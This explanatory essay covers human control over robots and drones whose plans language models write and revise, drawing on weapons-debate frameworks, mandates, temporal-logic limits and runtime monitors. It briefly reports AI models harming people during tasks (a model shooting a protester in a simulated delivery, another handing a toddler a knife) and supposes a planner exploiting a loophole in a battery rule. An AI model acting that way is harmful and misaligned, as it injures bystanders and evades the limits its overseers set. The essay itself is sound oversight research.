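# Meaningful human control over machines that write and revise their own instructions

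## Machines that run on plans written by AI

For most of their history, robots followed instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Since about 2022, a growing number have followed instructions that an artificial intelligence (AI) model writes. This is usually a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. A person states a goal, the model works out the steps, and the machine carries them out. The machine may be a warehouse robot, a vehicle, a planetary rover or a weapon. Some machines also send the model new camera images while they work, and the model revises the steps.

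A person who approves a machine's first plan may never see the steps it finally takes, because the machine can revise the plan. This makes meaningful human control harder to keep. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and means control by people who can understand, steer and answer for what a machine does, rather than people who are merely present. How hard such control is to keep depends a good deal on what the AI model writes and when.

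### Goal, plan, control software and revision

Suppose a warehouse supervisor types this to a robot: "Bring the blue crate from bay 4 to packing table 2, and stay out of aisle 3." The sentence states a goal and one limit. A model turns it into an executable plan, meaning instructions the machine can carry out as they stand, such as driving to bay 4 and gripping the crate. The control software runs beneath the plan and contains nothing about crates or tables. It reads the wheel and joint sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors so that the robot follows its current instruction.

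Suppose the supervisor approves the plan and the robot sets off, but a pallet blocks aisle 2. The model writes a new route past the loading dock. This is a field revision, a change the machine makes to its plan after a person has approved it. A detour through aisle 3 would also be a field revision, but it would break the supervisor's limit even though it served the goal.

Engineers keep the plan and the control software apart because language models are slow and the same request can produce different answers. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, express the arrangement as a formula. For a single machine it comes down to

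u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ))

where u is the command to the motors at time t, x is the machine's measured state and κ is the control law. The term θ stands for the settings in the model's latest answer, which arrived at time tₖ: a target position, say, or a limit on speed. The control law recalculates u every few milliseconds. New settings arrive only every few seconds or minutes, and the old ones stay in force in between, or for longer if a call to the model fails.

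Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as an error added to the ideal settings. If the control law responds smoothly to its settings, the disturbance to the motors is at most a fixed multiple of that error, so a bounded error cannot destabilize a well-designed machine. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. Even if proven, the guarantee would cover only the motion, so a robot could still steadily carry the wrong crate to the wrong table.

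### How a model turns a request into a plan

A developer begins by listing the functions that the robot offers, each with a name, the values it needs and a line of description. The warehouse robot might offer `go_to`, `find`, `pick_up`, `put_down` and `ask_person`. Software around the model puts this list together with the supervisor's request and the latest sensor data. A plain language model needs the sensor data in words or numbers, while a vision-language model takes camera images directly. The model then generates its output piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. For the crate, the result might be a short program:

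```
go_to("bay 4", avoid="aisle 3")
crate = find("blue crate")
if crate is None:
    ask_person("There is no blue crate at bay 4. What now?")
else:
    pick_up(crate)
    go_to("table 2", avoid="aisle 3")
    put_down(crate, "table 2")
```

An ordinary program reads this output, checks that the functions exist and the values make sense, and runs the functions. It can return the results to the model, which then writes the next steps.

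Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model for robots, works this way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the robot's navigation and movement controls as tools and stream video, audio or text into the model. In a demonstration, the model called the functions of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. The model also uses the video to track whether a step is complete, which determines when the robot retries or moves on. This tracking is far from exact. When asked to sort video frames into five levels of progress, the model chose the right level 57.4% of the time, though some misses may have been off by only one level.

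How well an AI model programs a robot depends heavily on the functions it is given. Researchers from Nvidia and three American universities tested twelve leading models at writing robot programs. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without building blocks that people had designed, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

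The list of available functions also determines which actions can appear in a plan, whether or not the goal requires them. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated, armed robot whose only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. Three of the five models never shot anyone. Without a firing function, the robot could not have shot the protester under any model's control.

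### Four forms of output

Models can express the crate request in several ways, which leave more or less of the work to other software.

| Form | The crate request in that form | What other software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Points on the warehouse floor, in metres: (12.0, 3.5), (12.0, 9.0), (4.5, 9.0) | Steering and speed between the points; a separate instruction for the grip |
| Action list | Go to bay 4; pick up the blue crate; go to table 2; put it down | The route, and how to drive and grip |
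| Program code | The program above, with its branch for a missing crate | The workings of each function |
| Direct motor commands | A target angle for every joint, replaced many times a second | Little beyond moving each joint to its target |

Waypoints, action lists and programs can be complete before the machine moves. A supervisor can plot the waypoints on a floor plan, read the list, or trace what the program would do if an object it needs were missing. Even a long program can be read in advance, though this may take real work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, produced 1,045 lines of code in a test with a robot dog.

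Direct motor commands typically come from a vision-language-action model, which turns text and camera images into movements. The model calculates each command from the current image, which depends on what the previous command did to the world. The later commands therefore do not exist when the robot starts. A supervisor also cannot read the rule that will produce them, because it is spread across the model's vast number of numerical weights.

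Some of these models also produce readable text. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, generates reasoning steps before it acts, which lets robots explain their decisions, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). That text is separate from the command and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) make this caveat about their own experiment, in which language models controlled the temperature of a box. Once a minute, the model set the heater's power, switched the fan on or off, and gave an explanation. A person could have read every command before it took effect, since a minute is long enough and "heater at 40%, fan off" is easy to understand. Nobody could have read the next hour's commands in advance, because they depended on future temperatures.

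### From the first systems to current robots

*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, cites two early systems that set the pattern. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn and colleagues had a language model rate how useful each skill on a fixed list would be as the next step. A second estimate rated the robot's chance of completing each skill from its current situation, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined score. In *Code as Policies*, which first circulated later that year, Liang and colleagues had the model write a program instead. *ALRM* (2026) notes that such early efforts often suffered from static planning, in which the model wrote a plan once and did not revise it. Another early system, Inner Monologue, fed descriptions of the scene back to the model so that it could plan again after a failure. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026)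 places this step at the start of work on feedback.

Replanning is now a standard feature. Google splits the job between two models. ER 2 plans tasks that last several minutes (Google DeepMind, 2026), and a vision-language-action model moves the body. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), published on 10 November, describes the newest of these movement models. Google tried the pairing on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. The planning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the success rate as 96%, but adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. Without those details, the figure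 is hard to compare with a human worker's.

General-purpose models that weren't built for robots can now do some of this work too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from late November in which models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each task, a model had five practice rounds and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The robot therefore ran partly on instructions the model had written for its own later use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation scene. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

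Bad plans can come from misreading the scene as well as from clumsiness. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, each presented both as a written story and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models almost always behaved well in the stories. In the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not carry over to real homes. But the results suggest that a model's good answers to written stories are weak evidence about the plans it will write from a camera image.

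### Planning at a base and replanning on board

A model can write the whole plan at a base before the machine sets out, where people have time to review it. Claude planned a route for the Mars rover Perseverance this way, from Earth. Alternatively, the model can run on the machine itself and plan again as the machine's view changes.

*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for rovers. The operator writes little of the plan, supplying only a destination and a short description, "drivable ground". A vision-language model scores every pixel of the camera image from 0 to 1 by how well it fits that description. The software projects the scores onto a map of the eight metres ahead and adjusts them for the size of the rover. A conventional planner then finds the quickest path and turns it into waypoints. The rover keeps no lasting map, so the system makes a new plan from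 each new image, about once a second. On the physical rover, a simple controller steered towards the waypoints 100 times a second.

In trials on Earth, the rover avoided all fixed obstacles but succeeded in only two of five outdoor runs with moving obstacles. Ku and colleagues attribute the failures to poor image scoring in outdoor light and the lag between the two rates.

The planner assigns each patch of ground a speed of 8V + 0.1, where V is the adjusted score. Ground with a score of 0 gets a speed of 0.1, so the planner treats a metre of the worst ground as equal to 81 metres of the best. It will avoid a rock field if there is a reasonable way round, but it does not rule out any ground. An operator would therefore be wrong to read "drivable ground" in the plan as a prohibition on everything else.

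Where the model runs and when it plans are separate matters. A warehouse robot can replan constantly through a model in a distant data centre, as long as the connection holds. Other models, such as the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), run on the robot's own hardware, so the robot can keep choosing new movements after it loses contact with the people in charge.

### In, on and out of the loop

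Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's decision. With a human in the loop, the machine takes a given step only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the step or watches closely enough to stop it, though somebody may have started the machine and may read its records afterwards.

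People often apply these phrases to a whole machine, but a single errand involves many decisions, and the supervisor's role can differ from one to the next. The warehouse supervisor is in the loop for the route if the robot waits for approval before it leaves. When the robot swerves around a trolley while the supervisor watches, ready to press a stop button, the supervisor is on the loop. The supervisor is out of the loop for the control software's constant corrections to the wheels, and no one would want the supervisor involved in those. If the crate is missing, the robot asks what to do, and the supervisor is back in the loop.

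In the robot-dog test, a person was also in the loop for some actions but not others. A researcher approved Claude's commands and its move from each task to the next, but not each movement of the dog's legs. Claude completed four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for a team of non-experts helped by an older Claude model, so the approvals followed one another quickly.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes by itself once the area is clear. Few people would want a robot to ask permission before it stops, but a factory might well want a worker to approve the restart.

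Speed and distance limit how people can control a rover. Nobody can approve its waypoints once a second, but an operator standing in the same field can watch it and stop it. An operator on Earth can't do this for a rover on Mars, because a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive. In tests by Ku and colleagues, a simulated Perseverance rover moved at 0.7 metres a second. At that speed, a rover would cross the eight metres visible to its planner in about eleven seconds.

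## What makes human control meaningful

Someone who approves forty of a machine's plans an hour, or approves one without a map of the place where it will be carried out, is formally in the loop but has little real control over what the machine does. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and engineers have tried to state what is missing in such cases. They started with weapons, but the tests they proposed also apply to civilian machines, such as the one in the following invented case.

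### A vineyard, a school and a change of plan

A contractor sprays vineyards with a drone. At 9:00 the operator types: "Spray the four vineyards on this farm, keep the legal 20 metres from buildings and finish by noon." A language model turns this into a route. The operator checks the route against a map and sees that the vineyard beside the village school comes last, at about 11:30, when the children will be in class. The operator approves the plan and moves on to three other drones.

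At 10:00 the wind picks up on the hillside where the drone is working. The model moves the sheltered vineyard beside the school to the front of the queue, and the operator's screen shows the notice "Order changed: wind." The drone starts there at 10:15, during morning break, and some of the spray drifts over the playground.

The drone stayed within its mandate, which is the goal, limits, permitted actions and time period that a person has authorised. It sprayed only the four vineyards, kept 20 metres from buildings and was on course to finish by noon. But the operator had approved the plan partly for a reason that the plan didn't state. The drone's safeguards were a camera that cuts off the spray if a person is directly below, a stop button for the operator, and a log of every plan, approval and revision.

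### Origins in the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to an apparent contradiction in British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and potentially entirely legal.

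Article 36 argued that "human control" had to mean more than setting the parameters of a mission, since somebody would do that for even the most autonomous weapon. It wanted human control over each attack, a requirement it has also described as "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The operator and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. An attack might include several targets, but control would lose its meaning if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh thought.

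*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for UN delegates, derives the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without clear awareness of the situation, does not substantively control the machine.

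The vineyard case falls between these extremes. The operator was involved, and at 9:00 did more than just press a button. Roff and Moyes list several things that strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. They also want the user to start the machine while the information behind that decision is still relevant. The problem in the vineyard was that by 10:15 the operator's information had the right place but the wrong time.

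The verdict also depends on what the human is supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling whether they meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. The vineyard operator controlled the drone as a whole and could have stopped it at any moment, but exercised no control over the spraying beside the school at that hour. The go-ahead at 9:00 covered all four vineyards if they count as one job, but if each is a separate act, the drone began one of them without the positive human action that Article 36 demands.

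### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied the theory on which most later work builds. The introduction to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also credits them with the concept, though it was already five years old in 2018. They adapted the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see why they should go outside to help someone in the street, but the phobia stops them from acting on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of its users' decision process, and they set two conditions for control.

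Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. To make "respond" precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which looks at what would happen if the facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property.

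For the drone, let P stand for "children are outside beside the vineyard". Tracking requires that both of these hold:

- If P were true, the drone would register P and keep away.
- If P were false, the drone would not register P and could go ahead.

The drone fails on the first line. It would have flown the same route at the same time if the school had been closed that day, so the children made no difference to what it did. A machine can miss one relevant reason completely and still track another well. The drone did respond to the wind, which is also relevant because it carries spray off target.

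The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. A defender of the drone could argue that it tracked the reasons of the lawmakers who decided that 20 metres from a building was safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. They also point out that changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes, can help as much as improving the machine. Spraying during the school holidays would have a similar effect.

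The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive carefully at the time of a crash but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

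In the vineyard case, suppose the developer knows that the model reorders jobs without considering what lies next to them, but assumes that this is the operator's concern. The operator accepts responsibility for the spraying but believes that an approved order stays fixed. Tracing requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does, and here nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. This split produces a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

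Tracing fails here because the person who answers for the drone did not expect this kind of change, not simply because the plan was revised in the field. If the operator had known that the model might change the order and had approved the plan anyway, responsibility would lead back to the approval at 9:00, much as the driver's leads back to the first drink.

Neither condition makes a machine's conduct good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Likewise, an operator who cared only about finishing by noon would have had better control of the drone without making the children any safer.

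### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team can work on.

| Property | Ways to achieve it | The vineyard drone |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operational design domain, which the machine stays within | Workshops with the people affected; geofences, which are software boundaries on a map | It stayed within its limits, but they covered buildings and left out people outdoors |
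| Compatible pictures of the task, and of each other's limits, in person and machine | Deciding what each must communicate to the other, and when | The operator took the order as fixed, while the model treated it as open to change |
| Enough ability and authority for people to act on their responsibility | Early alerts, training, sensible division of tasks | The operator had a stop button and fifteen minutes, but the notice did not mention the school |
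| Explicit links between the machine's actions and people aware of their responsibility | Logs of human decisions; explanations of what is at stake | The log leads back to the approval, but the operator did not realise what that approval allowed |

The first property builds on the car industry's term "operational design domain", which means the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which automated driving is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the term to cover what a system ought to do, as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use of it.

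For the third property they adopt a rule that amounts to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The vineyard operator had full authority over the drone but less ability to control it, because a three-word notice gave the operator no reason to look up from the other drones.

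The fourth property has two parts. An investigator should be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, which the drone's log allows. People who make a decision with moral implications should also be aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. The drone's operator was not aware of this, so although a complete log would help an inquiry, it would not have helped the children.

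Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each of the four properties as necessary and as a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful control, but a system with all four may still fall short. The drone has some of each, so it is poorly designed but not uncontrolled.

### Three roles and a wider circle of people

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from what people are for. They derive three roles from the law of war, criminal law and respect for human dignity:

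- As a **fail-safe actor**, a person catches the errors that engineered safeguards miss.
- As an **accountability attractor**, a person has enough control for a court to hold them responsible fairly.
- As a **moral agency enactor**, a person makes sure that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property do not fall to a machine.

In the drone case, nobody filled the fail-safe role. The camera pointed only straight down, and the person who might have made up for that was busy elsewhere. The accountability role was weak because the operator could plausibly say that nobody had warned them the order might change. Nobody filled the third role either, because nobody decided to expose the children to the spray. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote about armed conflict, though, and requiring a human decision for every small risk a farm machine creates would go too far. For civilian machines, the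 third role makes most sense where serious harm is possible.

They also reject a single standard for all weapons. They describe five levels of control, from a person selecting every target to a program selecting and attacking targets without further human involvement. The right level depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. By default, a person must choose the target unless states have agreed on an exception. They would allow a lower level for targets that people chose during planning, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed that might make the attack unlawful. Such a check at 10:15 might have saved the vineyard operator, if it had covered the playground.

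The most recent of these frameworks, Calvert's (2025) *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looks beyond the operator. It sorts the people who influence a machine by how close they are to its operation. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and trainers, and then by regulators and society. An assessor maps these groups, asks how each can control and correct the system, and then checks tracking and tracing across all of them. Calvert also calls for redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when the user cannot, and notes that earlier theory left it out.

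In the vineyard case, the map includes people whom the other tests can easily miss. The developer could change the model to check what borders each vineyard. A regulator could extend the 20-metre rule to playgrounds. If anyone had asked, the school could have told the contractor when break was. But the framework does not establish how much influence is enough, and Calvert leaves the details of shared control to each application.

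It also overstates how much learning improves control. Calvert counts a machine's learning from experience as one way that control improves. But a spraying drone might learn from this morning only that visiting sheltered vineyards first saves time. It would then finish earlier and still take no account of the children.

### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that, when it comes to meaningful human control, "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Six years later, Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition, and noted that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and ambiguous.

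Defenders concede part of this. Roff and Moyes explain that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to show that the concept needs further collective definition. This openness helped diplomats, because governments that disagreed about where to draw the line could still negotiate about the same thing. It is of little use to an engineer who must decide whether a drone is ready to sell.

The theories are more useful to the engineer. In the vineyard case, they start from different premises but lead to much the same diagnosis, which is specific enough to act on: the operator's approval depended on a time of day that the machine was free to change, and nothing alerted the operator when it did. But the theories don't establish how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that nobody can say how much of each property is sufficient without studying the particular setting. Amoroso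 and Tamburrini come closest to a threshold with their if-then rules, which would assign a minimum level of control to each combination of weapon, task and place, but would depend on states agreeing to them.

### Can control lie in the orders given beforehand?

Some writers hold that a person can exercise all the control that matters before the machine starts. The simplest version of this argument is that people write the software. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that the instructions that run an autonomous weapon embody decision processes that humans defined. The argument is much weaker when a trained model writes the plan, since no programmer wrote a rule that put the school's vineyard first.

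A stronger version relies on planning. Roorda, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. On this view, nobody needs to be involved at the moment of attack, and a commander who uses the weapon outside the conditions it suits is clearly at fault.

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the fullest defence of prior authority. Devitt argues that command can secure responsibility without constant direct control. Some machines, such as systems that fire at incoming missiles, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as vessels on long ocean patrols, act so rarely that a watcher's attention drifts, and a swarm has too many members to supervise one by one. Training can speed up a person's reflexes but not careful moral reasoning. Devitt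 therefore wants people to do that reasoning in advance, using simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, and to set out the result in an "advance control directive".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long in advance. They doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they do. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that conditions change after launch. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept control at the planning stage only where the limits on space and time are so tight that a human really chooses each target, as in an order to destroy a particular line of tanks but not in an order to search an area and attack any suitable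 targets found there.

Prior command would have worked in the vineyard if the operator had added "not beside the school during break". The operator knew about the break and had taken it into account, but nobody had asked for it in writing. Advance orders can cover only what people foresee and write down, so they suit short tasks in familiar places. The longer a machine runs and the more freely it revises its plan, the more people have to foresee. Devitt presents command as one way to understand meaningful control and leaves the specific limits to each deployment, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest.

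### Are today's models too unpredictable?

Most of these accounts predate the use of large language models to plan a machine's actions. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that foundation models strain the usual approach. Developers train these models, which include language models, on vast datasets and adapt them to many tasks. Traditionally, a supervisor plans a task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result, and the division of labour is settled throughout. People steer a foundation model with open-ended instructions while it works, and its provider may update it between jobs. Its answers also vary between runs. GPT-5.6, in control of the armed delivery robot, shot the protester in some runs and not in others, so a person who had watched one run could not have relied on the next to go the same way.

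Tsamados and colleagues also doubt that anyone can specify a moral operational design domain for a complex environment, because it contains too many unknowns. The vineyard case supports this doubt, since the contractor thought of buildings but not playgrounds.

The objection only partly undermines the older accounts. Tracking never required certainty, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems that respond to the relevant facts reliably enough for the purpose. A machine's behavior can also be predictable when its plan is not, for example if separate software keeps the drone out of a marked area whatever the model writes. The objection is more serious for any test that relies on a person reading the plan and foreseeing what will happen, as the vineyard operator tried to do.

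Tsamados and colleagues propose replacing supervision with teaming, in which control results from people and machines working together. In the vineyard, a good teammate would have asked the operator at 10:00 whether there was a reason to leave the school until last, and the operator could have answered in seconds. That would greatly improve tracking, but it would not replace tracing, because a drone cannot share the blame and the person who answers for the team must still understand what the drone may do.

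### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can put these questions to the people who build and run a machine that revises its own plans:

1. What exactly is the person supposed to control: the machine as a whole, one kind of action, or each single action?
2. What did the person know when they approved the plan, and will it still be true when the machine acts?
3. Which of the person's reasons for approving appear in the machine's limits, and which exist only in the person's head?
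4. If the facts behind those reasons changed, would the machine act differently, and has anyone tested this?
5. Who both understands how the machine may change its plan and accepts that they will answer for the result?
6. After a change, does that person learn what it affects, with enough time and attention to stop it?
7. Can an investigator follow each action back to a human decision?
8. Who else could be harmed, and did anyone ask them?

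## Setting limits and deciding which changes need a person

The vineyard operator approved a route partly for a reason that the drone's limits didn't include, so the model could revise the route in a way that went against that reason without breaking any of the limits. Whoever writes a mandate has to turn such reasons into limits, then decide which revisions the machine may make in the field without a person's approval.

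### Writing the mandate

In an invented example, an inspector sends a drone to photograph the twelve piers of a road bridge over a river. A language model writes the route and can revise it in flight. The council has closed the riverside path until 11:00, and a rowing club's landing stage lies 60 metres downstream of the route.

| Part of the mandate | What the inspector writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Sharp photographs of all twelve piers |
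| Area | Within 50 metres of the approved route on either side; never above the road |
| Time and expiry | 9:00 to 11:00, after which the whole mandate lapses |
| Permitted actions | Fly, hover, photograph, land; nothing else |
| Resource budgets | Return when the battery falls below 30%; at most 20 revisions by the model |
| Assumptions | The riverside path stays closed; wind stays below 8 metres a second |
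| Fallback | Hover for two minutes, then fly back along the approved route and land |

The goal needs a test for when the job is done. "Inspect the bridge" would let the model tick off a pier after one blurred picture. The list of permitted actions works better than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can think of everything a drone should not do. The vineyard operator lacked the row for assumptions, which would have read "the children are in class".

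A budget can also limit replanning. *DiMuRe* (2026), a system that helps robots recover from failed tasks, calls its AI planner at most once per task, and only if the robot has at least 80 steps left in its budget. The planner then gets up to 32 rounds, and each piece of code it writes can run for up to 45 seconds. These caps stop a robot from retrying forever, but they don't restrict what a revision contains, so they cannot replace the other rows.

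Diplomats in the UN weapons talks call such limits "mission parameters". EU machinery law similarly confines self-evolving machines to a defined task and movement space.

### From a sentence to a rule that software can check

"Return when the battery falls below 30%" is clear enough for a human pilot. Software also needs to know how soon, and what counts as returning. A fuller version is: "Whenever the battery is below 30%, the drone must be on its way back within 10 seconds and must not turn round again." Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, expresses this as

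G ( b < 30 → F[0,10] G r )

Here b is the battery level in per cent, and r is true while the drone is flying back or has landed at its base. G means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if, then", and F[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

The second G is easy to forget. Without it, a drone could satisfy the formula by heading home for one second in every ten and taking photographs in between. A planner searching for a way to finish the job might well find this loophole, though no human pilot would read the sentence that way.

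Before the drone adopts a revision, software can predict the battery level along the new route and check whether it satisfies the formula. A headwind may drain the battery faster than predicted, so a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks actions as they happen, has to test the actual battery level against the same formula.

Somebody must also approve the formula. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for controlling software agents in which ordinary text has no authority. A program may translate a request into structured rules, but the person, or a policy service that the person trusts, has to approve those rules. For the bridge, the inspector should therefore see both the original sentence and what the formula permits, preferably shown through examples.

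Some limits are hard to measure directly. The inspector may want the drone not to disturb nesting birds, but the closest checkable rule might be to stay 15 metres from every nest on a map. That rule protects only the nests somebody has marked, much as the vineyard's 20-metre rule protected buildings but not the playground.

### Four classes of revision

The revisions a machine makes to its instructions in the field differ in how much of the person's decision they preserve. How much they preserve is a better guide to who should decide on a revision than how hard the revision is to compute.

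| Class | At the bridge | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small motion corrections | A gust pushes the drone a metre sideways and it steers back | The control software | A person would be too slow, and the plan stays the same |
| Rerouting or reordering | The drone flies round a moored barge, or photographs pier 9 before pier 8 | The machine, within limits on total deviation, with notice to the operator | The job is the same, but place and time may matter to people nearby |
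| New actions or resources | The drone wants to press a sensor against a pier, or call in a second drone | A person, before the machine acts | Nobody has yet weighed the effects |
| Changes to the goal, target or limits | The drone wants to inspect the railway bridge next door, or cross above the road | The person who issued the mandate, or someone with equal authority | The machine would otherwise be writing its own orders |

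Engineers already sort revisions, though usually to save computing time. In *EFLUX* (2026), a planner for teams of robots, conventional software slightly moves waypoints that are too close to an obstacle before it queries the language model again. A change of goal triggers a complete new plan. These boundaries are similar to those in the table, but EFLUX handles a new goal with more computation, while under a mandate a new goal must go to a person.

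A change can't be classified by the function's name alone. The inspector's list includes "fly", but flying into a branch to push it out of the picture would effectively be a new action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction with a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to $10,000. That permission does not authorise every order within the limit, because authorisation also depends on the circumstances of each order. Likewise, permission to take photographs need not cover a photograph centred on a stranger's window.

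A person's involvement also does not always amount to a decision. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator steps in when a robot fails at a physical action. The language model then receives the outcome and chooses what to do next. This is a sensible way to help a stuck robot, but the operator has fixed one step without approving the plan again.

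In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) defends leaving people out of the loop in many cases. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from those the user offloads it onto, and argues that the extending kind remain under meaningful human control even when nobody supervises them. A detour round a barge extends the inspector's will because it serves a decision the inspector has already made, but choosing the railway bridge does not.

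### A rule for accepting revisions

Let p₀ be the plan that a person last approved, and p₁, p₂ and so on the revisions since then. A new revision pₙ may proceed without a person only if it meets three conditions:

- **Same goal:** g(pₙ) = g(p₀)
- **Every limit kept:** pₙ ⊨ φ for each limit φ in the mandate
- **Total deviation within budget:** d(p₀, p₁) + d(p₁, p₂) + … + d(pₙ₋₁, pₙ) ≤ D

The function g picks out a plan's goal, and the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". For the bridge drone, the distance d between two plans is the largest gap in metres between matching points on the two routes, and D is 50 metres. If a revision fails, the model can propose another or the drone can request re-authorisation. When a person approves a new plan, that plan becomes p₀ and the sum resets to zero.

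When the drone corrects for a gust, its plan doesn't change, so there is no revision to test. Pressing a sensor against a pier breaks the limit on permitted actions, and inspecting the railway bridge changes the goal. Rerouting and reordering are the only revisions that can pass.

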